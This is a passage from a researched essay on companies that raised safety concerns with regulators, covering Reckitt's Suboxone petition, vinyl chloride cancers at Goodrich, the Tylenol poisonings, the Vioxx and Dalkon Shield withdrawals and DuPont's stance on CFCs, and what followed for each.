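Reckitt Benckiser Pharmaceuticals made Suboxone, which treats opioid addiction. The tablets won approval in October 2002 and lost their protection from generic competition in 2009, according to GaBI Online's *FDA approves generic opiate-dependency drugs* (2013). Reckitt had meanwhile started selling the same medicine as a film. The consumer group Public Citizen calculated that film sales doubled in the year to August 2012 while tablet sales fell by 19%, and that film had 70% of the Suboxone market by September.

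On 25 September 2012, Reckitt announced that it was discontinuing the tablets because children were swallowing them by accident. The same day, it asked the FDA to require every manufacturer of similar medicines to run educational campaigns and to sell each dose in its own child-resistant packaging. It also asked the agency to approve no generics until it had decided whether safety was the reason for the withdrawal. Two days later, a consultancy that had also petitioned over OxyContin asked the FDA to rule on that question.

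Reckitt kept distributing Suboxone tablets until March 2013, nearly six months after calling them a danger to children. By then it had moved most patients to the film, so it was giving up the smaller and shrinking part of its Suboxone sales. Both facts make the withdrawal weak evidence of a real safety concern. A company might reasonably phase out an addiction medicine slowly to keep patients from relapsing, but that would not explain why generic versions had to wait.

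As evidence, Reckitt offered a new analysis of accidental exposures among children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, later told a court that Reckitt had worked with an outside consultancy on the summary of a study that "allegedly supported" the petition (FTC, 2014). On 22 February 2013, the FDA rejected the petition in full, concluding that the data did not justify the extra measures, as Reckitt's parent company, Reckitt Benckiser, acknowledged in *FDA Decision on Citizen's Petition* (2013). The FDA approved two generic versions that day and referred Reckitt's conduct to the FTC.

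The FDA issued its formal ruling in June. *Determination That SUBOXONE (Buprenorphine Hydrochloride and Naloxone Hydrochloride) Sublingual Tablets* (2013) records that the agency had updated its review and found nothing to indicate that the tablets "were, or should have been" withdrawn for safety. The words "should have been" extend the test beyond the company's own reason for a withdrawal to whether safety justified it. Reckitt had stated its reason publicly, and the FDA ruled against it by judging whether that reason was sound.

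The FTC (2014) says it sent Reckitt Benckiser a formal demand for documents on 13 June 2013 and was asking a court to enforce it more than a year later. In July 2019, Reckitt agreed to pay $1.4 billion to end federal investigations into Suboxone, including $50 million to settle the FTC's charges, but denied wrongdoing. Indivior, the drug business it had spun off, agreed to pay $600 million a year later. An Indivior subsidiary also pleaded guilty to making false statements to the Massachusetts Medicaid programme about the film's safety around children, the subject on which the company had asked the FDA to act.

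### Judging the evidence apart from the motive

Purdue and Reckitt had much the same commercial motive. Each had a newer version to sell, faced cheap generic copies of the old one, and told the FDA that safety was the reason for the change. If the FDA had judged them by motive, it would have had to treat them alike. It accepted Purdue's claim because tests showed a difference between the old and new tablets, and rejected Reckitt's because the exposure data did not support it. The OxyContin notice does not discuss what Purdue stood to earn. In the Suboxone case, the FDA left the question of motive to the FTC.

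A third decision from the same months supports this reading. Endo had replaced its opioid painkiller Opana ER with a version meant to resist crushing, and it wanted the same finding that Purdue had obtained. The FDA decided against Endo in *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013), so generic manufacturers could keep copying the original. In 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling the new version because people were injecting it.

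Bayes' rule explains why an official can judge the evidence separately from the company's motive. If a company would ask for a ban whether or not its product was dangerous, the request should not change the official's estimate of the danger. An alarming result from a reliable test should still raise that estimate, by the same amount whether the company asked out of greed or conscience. Dismissing the test because the company was greedy would be a mistake that might lead to deaths.

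A company's motive matters when it chooses which tests the official sees. Suppose a safe product gives an alarming result in one test out of twenty. A company that runs ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one alarming result by luck, and if it reports only that one, the official will be badly misled. Perlman's companies could decide what to reveal and when, because regulators depended on them for data. An official can address this problem by obtaining all the results or having someone else repeat the tests. The FDA could come close to that with OxyContin because it had the records of both versions and could review other studies of their abuse. An agency that gets nearly all its information from the company issuing the warning has much less to check it against, so it should give the company's motive more weight.

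## Warnings that met a regulator able to act at once

On 22 January 1974, the chemical company B.F. Goodrich told federal officials that three men who had worked at its plastics plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. Government scientists inspected the plant two days later. By 5 April, OSHA had issued an emergency standard that cut the legal limit by 90% for the gas the men had handled. Goodrich had its own interests to protect, but officials could check its report against autopsies, and OSHA already had the power to act.

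### What the companies knew about vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC, a plastic used in pipes, flooring and packaging. The law allowed up to 500 parts per million (ppm) of it in the air that workers breathed. In many factories, workers also climbed into the reaction vessels, where the gas was much more concentrated, to chip hardened residue off the walls.

Some people in the industry had doubted the 500 ppm limit for years. In 1959 a toxicologist at Dow Chemical wrote to his counterpart at Goodrich that long exposure at that level would cause "rather appreciable injury", and asked him to keep the opinion confidential (quoted in Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), *Vinyl Chloride*). Dow recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961. University of Michigan researchers recommended the same figure in 1970, after the industry's trade association asked them why the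 bones in some workers' fingertips were softening. The industry kept to 500 ppm. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice who later heard the companies' case against OSHA, called their record one of "continued procrastination" (Clark (1975), in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*).

The first sign that vinyl chloride might cause cancer came in 1970, when the Italian scientist P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats that had breathed it at 30,000 ppm, sixty times the legal limit. Viola warned against drawing conclusions about people. Another Italian scientist, Cesare Maltoni, then found liver and kidney tumours in rats at 250 ppm, half the legal limit. American companies learned of Maltoni's results in confidence in late 1972 or January 1973.

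The companies knew that the results could ruin them. Vinyl chloride was also used as a propellant in hairspray, and in 1973 a supervisor at one company wrote of "essentially unlimited liability to the entire US population". A trade association document from the same year records a fear that withholding the results "could be construed as evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry". The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* quotes both.

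Accounts differ on what the companies then told the government. On 17 July 1973 they met officials of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that advises OSHA. According to Clark, the industry revealed the European results that day, and Environmental Law Reporter (1975) likewise describes six months of silence. But Sass and colleagues say the companies avoided mentioning Maltoni's findings. Both versions could be partly true if the companies mentioned tumours in animals but not how little gas had caused them.

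### From three deaths to a limit of 1 ppm

John Creech, the physician at Goodrich's Louisville plant, connected the deaths of three men who had angiosarcoma of the liver and had worked in the same part of the plant. Goodrich found a fourth case within a week of its report. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) put the number of U.S. cases at about 25 a year and the number of employees in that part of the plant at about 270.

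Nobody seriously thought this was chance, and a rough calculation shows why. Among some 210 million Americans, 25 cases a year is one for every 8.4 million people. At that rate, a group of 270 would see one case about every 31,000 years, but doctors had diagnosed four in just over six years. The real odds were less extreme, because older men get more cancer and many more than 270 people had passed through the department, but no plausible correction would make four cases unremarkable.

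After Goodrich's announcement, other companies searched their own records. Union Carbide, Goodyear and Firestone had all reported deaths by mid-April, and the count eventually reached 13.

OSHA held a hearing on 15 February. OSHA's *Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) singles out Maltoni's finding, presented there, of the same cancer in rats at 250 ppm, because employees were breathing the gas at about that concentration. So the results that the companies had held in confidence a year earlier became a main ground for the emergency standard of 50 ppm. Dow told the agency that 50 ppm was the right limit, and witnesses testified that factories could get below it.

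The 50 ppm limit lost its scientific support within days. The trade association had paid for an animal experiment of its own, and in April the laboratory reported that 2 of 200 mice exposed to 50 ppm had developed angiosarcoma of the liver. The association gave the result to the government. On 10 May OSHA proposed that employers reduce the gas to a level that instruments could not detect.

The six-month deadline for a permanent standard clearly hurried OSHA. By its own account, it called the next hearing as soon as possible because time was running out. It published the final rule on 4 October 1974, a day short of six months after the emergency standard. The rule set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with brief peaks of up to 5 ppm. OSHA took eight and a half months to get from Goodrich's report to a permanent rule, while its later standards took nearly eight years on average.

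The manufacturers, including Goodrich, sued. Goodrich's report had helped to produce a rule much stricter than the company was willing to accept, so it probably had not spoken up to burden its rivals, as Arco may have done with cleaner petrol. Clark's court upheld the rule in 1975 but delayed its start by a few months.

### Forecasts of ruin

Manufacturers had told OSHA that they could not comply. Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes* records the "firm opinion" of the Hooker company's engineers that its plants could not keep running under the proposed limit, and the same prediction from the plastics industry's trade society about its members. Producers had prepared their case together. The notes of a *Vinyl Chloride Safety Association Meeting* (1974) in Cleveland that May list the objections Air Products planned to submit, including that the standard was not feasible and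 could shut down the industry.

An industry-sponsored study put the cost of compliance at more than $25 billion, while OSHA's consultant, the Snell company, estimated about $1 billion. The companies actually spent between $228 million and $278 million and complied fully within 18 months, according to *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, a 1995 study by OTA, a research office of Congress. The industry's figure was therefore about a hundred times too high.

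Self-interest explains some of that error. Companies that want a looser rule gain from overstating the cost of a strict one, and officials could not see their accounts. But the consultant, Snell, had no such motive and was still wrong by a factor of four. Snell judged that the PVC plants could not reach 1 ppm with their existing technology. Within a year of the rule, a manufacturer was selling a new process that removed leftover gas from the plastic and also improved production.

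OSHA's prediction was more accurate, partly because the agency had seen the companies reduce exposure. Goodrich testified in the summer that it had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm since the start of the year. OSHA admitted that exposure in some jobs would stay above 1 ppm for a while and required respirators for those jobs. In a note added to the CDC report in 1997, Philip Landrigan, a former NIOSH official, wrote that employers had met the limit readily and that new cases of the cancer among these workers had almost disappeared.

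### How voluntary was Goodrich's disclosure?

Goodrich went to NIOSH without being ordered to. Its warning was public, but it kept making PVC. Historians disagree about how much credit the industry deserves for the warning.

Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner argued in their book *Deceit and Denial* (2002) that the companies had concealed the link with cancer. They relied on trade association papers that a lawyer suing thirty companies had obtained and kept in Louisiana. When Markowitz was later an expert witness for a worker with liver cancer, the chemical companies hired another historian, Philip Scranton, who wrote a 41-page critique accusing Markowitz of breaching professional ethics. The companies' lawyers also questioned five scholars who had reviewed the book for its publisher.

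Much of Scranton's critique concerned how the publisher had chosen and named those reviewers. He also objected that Markowitz and Rosner quoted selectively and wrote of "the industry" when there were only separate companies. The Nation, which openly sides with Markowitz and Rosner, reports that a vice-president of the American Historical Association found no breach of its standards. Markowitz and Rosner replied in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians* that the industry had bought Scranton's name.

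The important dates do not depend on who was right in that quarrel. Clark had set out much the same sequence in 1975, when he could draw on the trade association's own chronology, published the year before. Scranton's point about separate companies still matters, because Goodrich belonged to an industry that withheld Maltoni's results but was also the first company to report deaths, about a month after the third man died.

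Goodrich probably could not have kept the deaths quiet for long, though it seems to have had some choice about when they became known. Creech and Goodrich's medical director described the cases in a medical journal that same year, Maltoni was going to publish sooner or later, and the trade association had already worried in writing about looking like a conspirator. In an interview with PBS, Markowitz said the companies seemed to expect the story to come out eventually. Rosner was less sure, and the two agreed only that nobody in the industry had expected outsiders to read its internal documents.

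### Tylenol

Tylenol is an over-the-counter painkiller. In late September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had filled with cyanide. Investigators concluded that the poisoner had tampered with the bottles after they reached stores. No one has been charged with the murders.

Johnson & Johnson, whose subsidiary made Tylenol, had recalled it nationwide by 5 October. The recalled stock was worth $100 million, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020), and the company offered a $100,000 reward for catching the killer. FTLOScience's *Why Is Tamper Proof Packaging Important* reports that the recall covered more than 31 million bottles and that Tylenol's market share fell to 8%.

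The company gave up less than $100 million, because few people would have bought those bottles anyway. It also had a good commercial reason to be generous. Alan Hilburg, who advised the company at the time, later said he and his colleagues expected the public to judge it by its response rather than by the cause of the deaths (Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022)). They were right, and Tylenol regained its market share within a year.

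The FDA published a rule on 5 November, 37 days after the first deaths. It required most medicines sold without a prescription to come in packaging that would show signs of tampering. The agency used its existing authority over how companies make and pack drugs, so it did not need Congress. The original bottles had met every federal requirement, as FDA (1994) points out, because no requirement dealt with tampering. The agency had asked industry experts how to design better packages and based the rule on their recommendations. Makers of capsules and liquids had three months to comply, and all of them did, according to Freedonia Group's *40th Anniversary of the Tylenol Murders*.

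Drug companies supported the rule, partly because local governments had started writing their own. Cook County, which includes Chicago, passed an ordinance in early October that required sealed containers, and the city proposed another. A company that ships the same bottle to every state would much rather meet one federal standard than dozens of local ones, and the FDA's rule pre-empted the local ones. The companies also all faced frightened customers, and the Christian Science Monitor's *US revises package rules for over-the-counter drugs* (1982) described the rules as an effort to reassure them. Johnson & Johnson was going to seal its capsules in any case, and unveiled the new package six days after the rule appeared. The rule meant its competitors had to pay for seals too.

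Congress took longer. The House held a hearing two weeks after the deaths, but the Federal Anti-Tampering Act did not become law until October 1983. Unlike the packaging rule, which regulated manufacturers, the act made tampering with consumer products a federal crime, with a sentence of up to life in prison if someone died.

### A crime against a product and a danger inside it

Johnson & Johnson had no fault in Tylenol itself to admit, although people often cite the case as proof that a company can do well by admitting danger. Once the company had removed the poisoned bottles, the medicine was as safe as it had been before the poisonings. The company could add a seal to protect customers and keep selling the same medicine. Packaging could not have helped the patients who took Vioxx, because the drug itself caused the harm.

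The difference affects how officials treat a company. When a criminal is to blame, the company and the government want the same thing, and the company can call for a rule without giving evidence to people who might sue it over a defective product. A company whose own product is killing people has strong reasons to dispute the evidence and fight the rule, even if, like Goodrich, it reported the deaths itself.

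Vinyl chloride falls somewhere between the two. The danger came from the gas, which every manufacturer needed to make PVC. But the companies could stop the gas from escaping without changing the plastic they sold. OSHA expected the firms that shape PVC into finished goods, which employed well over 95% of the exposed workers, to meet the new limit almost immediately. A few dozen plants had to do most of the difficult engineering.

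In both cases, a remedy existed or was within reach, and the industry could pay for it and keep producing. The two agencies would have faced a much harder decision if the only remedy had been to stop making PVC or painkillers.

### Would the deaths alone have produced the rules?

The FDA would almost certainly have issued a rule after the Tylenol deaths even without a recall or warning from Johnson & Johnson. The deaths were on every television channel within days, and Cook County passed its own law before the FDA acted. If the company had refused to recall anything, the pressure for a rule would probably have been greater. Cooperation from Johnson & Johnson and its competitors made the rule quicker to write and spared the FDA a lawsuit, but neither the recall nor any company warning was the reason officials acted.

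The vinyl chloride deaths might have gone unnoticed for some time because they were few, spread over several years, and easy to mistake for something else. Doctors had diagnosed two of the four Goodrich men with cirrhosis and found the cancer only at autopsy. A hospital that treated one such patient had little reason to suspect his job. Creech could see the pattern because he knew where the men had worked, and the other companies reported their own cases only after Goodrich had reported its cases.

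OSHA could act without a warning from a company. In December 1971 it issued an emergency standard on asbestos after unions asked for one. *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson* (McGowan, 1974) describes the request. By then asbestos had killed or disabled thousands of workers, and its dangers were well known. A union could hardly have petitioned about a cancer that nobody had yet connected with vinyl chloride.

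Identified victims also made the legal case easier. OSHA's later emergency standard on asbestos relied on projected deaths and failed in court. In Clark's case, 13 workers had already died, and he upheld a limit of 1 ppm although no witness could say what level was safe. He also applied an easier test than a court would today, because the Supreme Court did not require OSHA to prove a significant risk until 1980.

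OSHA needed evidence to use its emergency powers, and without those powers it might have spent years in hearings. It had both in 1974, and again three years later with the pesticide DBCP. Maltoni's results would probably have forced OSHA to act eventually, once he published them and somebody found a worker with the same tumour. Goodrich's report most likely brought the rule forward by months, or possibly a few years, while thousands of people were breathing the gas at work.

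## Drug and device withdrawals that exposed gaps in the law

OSHA could order factories to cut vinyl chloride as soon as it had evidence of the danger. The FDA had less power over drugs already on sale. It could withdraw approval from an unsafe drug, but it could not dictate the wording of the label. Before 1976, it also could not review most medical devices before they went on sale. Congress closed the device gap that year, about two years after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, left the American market. It closed the labeling gap three years after the painkiller Vioxx left the market.

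### The trial that ended Vioxx

Merck began selling Vioxx, its brand of rofecoxib, in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen relieve arthritis but can cause ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx, which works more selectively, caused fewer of these problems. About 20 million people reportedly took it, and sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003, according to the Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

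The decisive evidence came from a trial called APPROVe, in which Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe the trial in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. It enrolled 2,586 people at 108 centres, all of whom had already had a polyp removed. Researchers assigned them to take either 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo every day for three years. Committees that did not know who was taking Vioxx reviewed every suspected heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot.

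They confirmed such events in 46 of the 1,287 patients on Vioxx and 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events for every 100 patients treated for a year, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). At those rates, there would be one extra event for about every 139 people who took Vioxx for a year. Ten patients died in each group, but the trial was far too small to detect a difference in deaths.

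A patient can easily accept a risk of that size, but it is still serious for a country. If all two million people taking Vioxx in September 2004 had faced the extra risk seen in the trial, they would have suffered about 14,000 additional events a year. The true figure could have been higher or lower, because many patients took other doses or used the drug only briefly, and the trial had excluded people with recent heart attacks.

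Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, testified that the trial's outside safety board alerted the company on the evening of 23 September. Merck telephoned the FDA on 27 September and announced a worldwide withdrawal on 30 September. The withdrawal was strictly voluntary. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004), published on the day of the announcement, states that Merck decided independently and that the agency had not yet reviewed the data in as much depth as the company had.

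The withdrawal was also expensive. According to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, Merck's shares fell 27% that day, to $33, and PBS (2004) put the loss in market value at about $26 billion. Gilmartin said Merck could probably have kept selling the drug with a new label. He may well have been right, since the FDA's outside advisers narrowly recommended letting Vioxx return in February 2005, though ten of the 32 had ties to the drug industry. Purdue and Reckitt had reason to protect a patent, but Merck was not doing so, since it had no newer painkiller of this kind on the American market.

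However, Merck gave up less by withdrawing Vioxx than the drug's past sales suggest. If it had kept selling the drug with a stronger warning, many patients would have stopped taking it, and anyone who later had a heart attack could have used the clinical trial against the company in court. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits it already faced.

### What Merck and the FDA knew before the withdrawal

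Critics pointed to an earlier Merck trial called VIGOR, which compared a high dose of Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach problems, but patients taking it had about five times as many heart attacks. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* notes that the trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them.

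Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to a protective effect of naproxen. Some evidence supported this, since naproxen has an aspirin-like effect on clotting and two trials in Alzheimer's patients had shown no such difference between Vioxx and placebo. But to explain a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin has prevented in trials. The more cautious reading was that Vioxx probably accounted for at least some of the difference.

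The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and discussed them with its advisers in February 2001, but the Vioxx label did not change until April 2002. The new text went under "Precautions" rather than the more prominent "Warnings". CBS News' *FDA Seeks Specific Vioxx Power* describes a struggle over the wording, which the agency had to negotiate with Merck. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's Office of Drug Safety, testified that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

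Documents from Merck further weakened its account. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, asked Gilmartin about a Merck-funded study that found a 35% higher risk of acute heart problems, and said that Merck had known the result since November 2003. Gilmartin replied that he did not know what the study had found. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, which draws on documents from later lawsuits, reports that an article on another Vioxx trial left out some patients' deaths. The article's first author said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial and written the first draft. In December 2005 the New England Journal of Medicine objected that the VIGOR paper had omitted three heart attacks. The VIGOR researchers replied that these had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

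The APPROVe results were also disputed. The 2005 paper reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which helped Merck in court against patients who had taken Vioxx for a shorter time. In June 2006 the journal corrected the paper because Merck had made a statistical error, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006). Merck stood by the 18-month claim, but the cardiologist Steven Nissen saw a higher risk after four months, the Los Angeles Times reported (2006). The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed patients for at least a year after treatment where possible and found that the relative risk changed little over time, which fits an early rise better than a delayed one.

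Merck acted promptly in the last week of September 2004, but it had spent the previous four years defending Vioxx against evidence it should have taken more seriously.

### From the Senate hearing to the 2007 Act

The Senate Finance Committee met on 18 November 2004, seven weeks after the withdrawal. Senators questioned Merck sharply but directed much of their anger at the FDA. Grassley called the agency's relationship with drug companies "far too cozy." He thanked Gilmartin for recalling Vioxx and told him that the committee's real concern was whether government agencies did their jobs.

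Graham had worked with the health insurer Kaiser Permanente on a study that linked high-dose Vioxx to 3.7 times the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death seen with its main competitor, Celebrex. He testified that his superiors pressed him to soften his conclusions that August, the month the FDA approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 22 September, eight days before the withdrawal, none of the managers at a meeting on the drug thought a safety problem remained. He blamed this partly on the FDA's structure, because the office that had approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later.

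Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States. Sandra Kweder, who spoke for the FDA, objected that these figures came from a mathematical model, not a count of deaths. She was right, but nobody could have counted them, because a heart attack caused by Vioxx looks the same as any other.

In March 2005, Kweder told another Senate committee that the FDA lacked the authority to tell a company "This is how your label has to look" (KFF Health News' *FDA Asks Congress for More Authority Over Prescription Drug Warning Labels*). Senator Edward Kennedy asked for the FDA to be given the power to require new labels and new trials. Two days later, a second FDA official contradicted Kweder, telling the senators that the agency needed no new authority (Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Divided Over Need for Policy Change*).

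The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, to examine the drug safety system. Graham predicted that nothing useful would come of it. *The Future of Drug Safety*, the institute's September 2006 report, recommended that Congress let the FDA require studies, order label changes and restrict how companies sold risky drugs, with fines for those that disobeyed.

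Congress did much of this in the FDA Amendments Act. The House passed it by 405 votes to 7 on 19 September 2007 and the Senate passed it unanimously the next day, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FDA Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). It became law on 27 September, almost three years after Merck's announcement.

Under the Act, the FDA can require a company to run safety studies on a drug already on sale. Such studies had been voluntary (Ropes & Gray, *Congress Passes Food and Drug Administration Amendments of 2007*, 2007). The FDA can also order a label change if talks with the company fail, normally within about two and a half months of raising the problem. The dispute over the Vioxx label ended 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results. For some drugs, the agency can impose a binding risk-management plan, which may limit who can prescribe them. The powers over studies and labels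 apply to all prescription drugs, including those of Merck's rivals.

The Act also required the FDA to search health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for doctors to report it. That might have helped with Vioxx. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reconstructed what such a system would have found in Europe, and a strong association between Vioxx and heart attacks appeared by the third quarter of 2000. But the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator watching thousands of drugs in 2000 would have had many false alarms to sort through.

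Congress did not create the independent drug safety office that Grassley had suggested, so the office that approves drugs kept its influence over them after approval.

### The Dalkon Shield

The Dalkon Shield was a plastic contraceptive that doctors placed in the womb. A. H. Robins began selling it across the United States in 1971 without having to show any federal agency that it was safe. More than two million American women used it. Bacteria could travel up its tail string, a bundle of fibres inside a sheath. Some women who became pregnant with the device in place developed severe infections, and several died.

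Robins warned doctors in May 1974. In June the FDA asked it to suspend sales, and it agreed on the 28th. If Robins had refused, the agency could have gone to court to seize the devices as dangerous, but it would have had to prove its case against a product already in use. Robins stopped sales because the FDA had asked, but it continued to defend the device and did not begin a campaign to have the remaining shields removed until 1984.

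President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976, 23 months after the suspension. The law sorted devices into three classes by risk and required companies to get approval for the riskiest before selling them.

The idea of federal review of medical devices predated Robins's Dalkon Shield and the injuries it caused. Members of Congress had discussed such review since the early 1960s, and President Nixon asked for it in 1969. In 1970, before the Shield was on national sale, a government study group under the physician Theodore Cooper proposed sorting devices by risk. Pacemakers and heart valves had also caused concern. The Senate passed a device bill in February 1974, nearly five months before Robins stopped selling the Shield.

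### Why the laws took two and three years

Political scientist Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) offers a way to understand these delays. It studies focusing events such as earthquakes and oil spills. His stricter definition covers events that are sudden, fairly rare and at least potentially harmful, and that the public and policy-makers learn of at almost the same time. The Tylenol poisonings easily meet this definition. Birkland found that such events have more effect when an organised group of experts or campaigners is ready to use them.

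John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently of one another. Specialists often work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. A law becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows can open unpredictably after a disaster or on a schedule, such as when a programme is about to expire.

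Graham had reminded the senators of two earlier drug disasters that led to laws. In 1937, a medicine made with a chemical related to antifreeze killed about 100 people, many of them children. A bill had been before Congress since 1933, and Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938. In July 1962, news reached the American public that thalidomide had caused birth defects in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the industry since 1959 and already had a bill, and a stricter drug law followed in October 1962.

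Supporters of device regulation also had a proposal ready when the Dalkon Shield was suspended, but it still took almost two years to become law. The House did not pass the Senate's bill before that Congress ended, so the Senate had to pass another in 1975. Having a proposal ready probably saved years of drafting, but it could not speed up the House, which had no deadline to vote.

With Vioxx, the proposals were less advanced. The FDA's own officials disagreed in 2005 about whether it needed more power, and the Institute of Medicine did not produce an authoritative list of proposals until late 2006. Congress then acted largely because of a deadline. Companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews of drugs and devices, and the agency's authority to collect them was due to expire on 1 October 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (P.L. 110-85)* (2010) calls the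 renewal of those fees the "primary impetus" for the law. The fees supplied about 18% of the agency's budget, so Congress could hardly let the bill fail, and supporters of drug safety attached their proposals to it.

Part of the three-year wait was therefore due to the schedule for renewing the drug fees. Congress had last renewed them in 2002, for five years, so the next renewal was due in 2007. If Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2006, the same Act might have followed within about a year, provided somebody had already worked out what it should contain.

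### What the withdrawals added to the injuries

Merck's announcement that it was withdrawing Vioxx became a focusing event because it put the drug's harm on the news everywhere at once. The heart attacks themselves had not had that effect, since they happened over five years, in different places, to people who were often old enough to have had one anyway.

The withdrawal also changed the debate. While Merck defended Vioxx, the FDA could treat Graham's findings as one side of a scientific disagreement, and a senior manager called his study "a scientific rumor". After the withdrawal, few people in Washington disputed that the drug was dangerous, and senators could ask why the agency had not acted sooner.

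The trial deserves some of the credit given to the withdrawal. If Merck had published the results and kept selling Vioxx under a stronger warning, Congress would probably have held hearings anyway. Kennedy and Grassley were already angry about the FDA's handling of antidepressants that increased suicidal thoughts in children. But the FDA could then have said that the system had worked, because a new risk had led to a new label. That was much harder to argue after Merck itself had withdrawn the drug because of its risks.

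The withdrawal probably also put pressure on Merck's competitors before the law changed. In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to stop selling Bextra, a similar painkiller, and Pfizer did. The agency also asked the makers of Celebrex and other drugs of this type to add prominent warnings about heart attacks and strokes. It could not order them to change the wording until Congress gave it that power two and a half years later.

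The Dalkon Shield suspension added less to the case for a device law, because doctors had already reported the infections, Robins admitted no defect, and the Senate had already voted for such a law. But it gave the bill's supporters a vivid example to show the House, since the FDA had been able to do little more than ask Robins to stop selling a device linked to several deaths.

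## DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

In the drug and device cases, Congress acted two or three years after the company stopped selling, but with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), governments acted first. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and six months later DuPont, the world's largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. The announcement may have helped to turn the treaty from an agreement to halve production into an agreement to end it.

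CFCs do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, and they are cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In the early 1970s, the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen and survives the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone loss is dangerous because the ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

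### A promise to stop, and ten years of opposition

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont then had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. The company helped to pay for research on the hypothesis and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. Its chairman said in newspaper advertisements that "we are prepared to stop production" if "reputable evidence" showed that some of these compounds caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. Smith (1998) quotes this pledge and a similar one to Congress.

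Many customers acted before the research was done. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its aerosols, and other large companies followed. The National Academy of Sciences upheld the hypothesis in 1976, according to an environmental report from the Clinton White House. Three federal agencies banned CFC propellants in March 1978 (EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993)). Smith estimates that DuPont lost a third of its CFC business. European producers such as Britain's ICI and France's Atochem kept selling CFCs for spray cans because their governments rejected the American approach. By Maxwell and Briscoe's figures, American manufacturers lost about 20% of the world market because of the ban.

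In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the limits to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. By then the National Academy had predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped organise producers and users into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed further controls. Over the next few years the predicted loss fell to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

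### Support for a treaty in 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, later told the Senate that most scientists at first considered this "ozone hole" an anomaly, because no model had predicted it (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*). But the hole frightened the public in a way that a slow decline had not.

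Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in June 1986. They found that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario, and advised holding production at its current level. Senior managers agreed. That September, the Alliance announced that it would accept international limits, and DuPont followed with a statement dated 26 September. The company still saw no immediate hazard, but thought it "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" while research continued. It added that, given the incentive, substitutes could be on the market in about five years.

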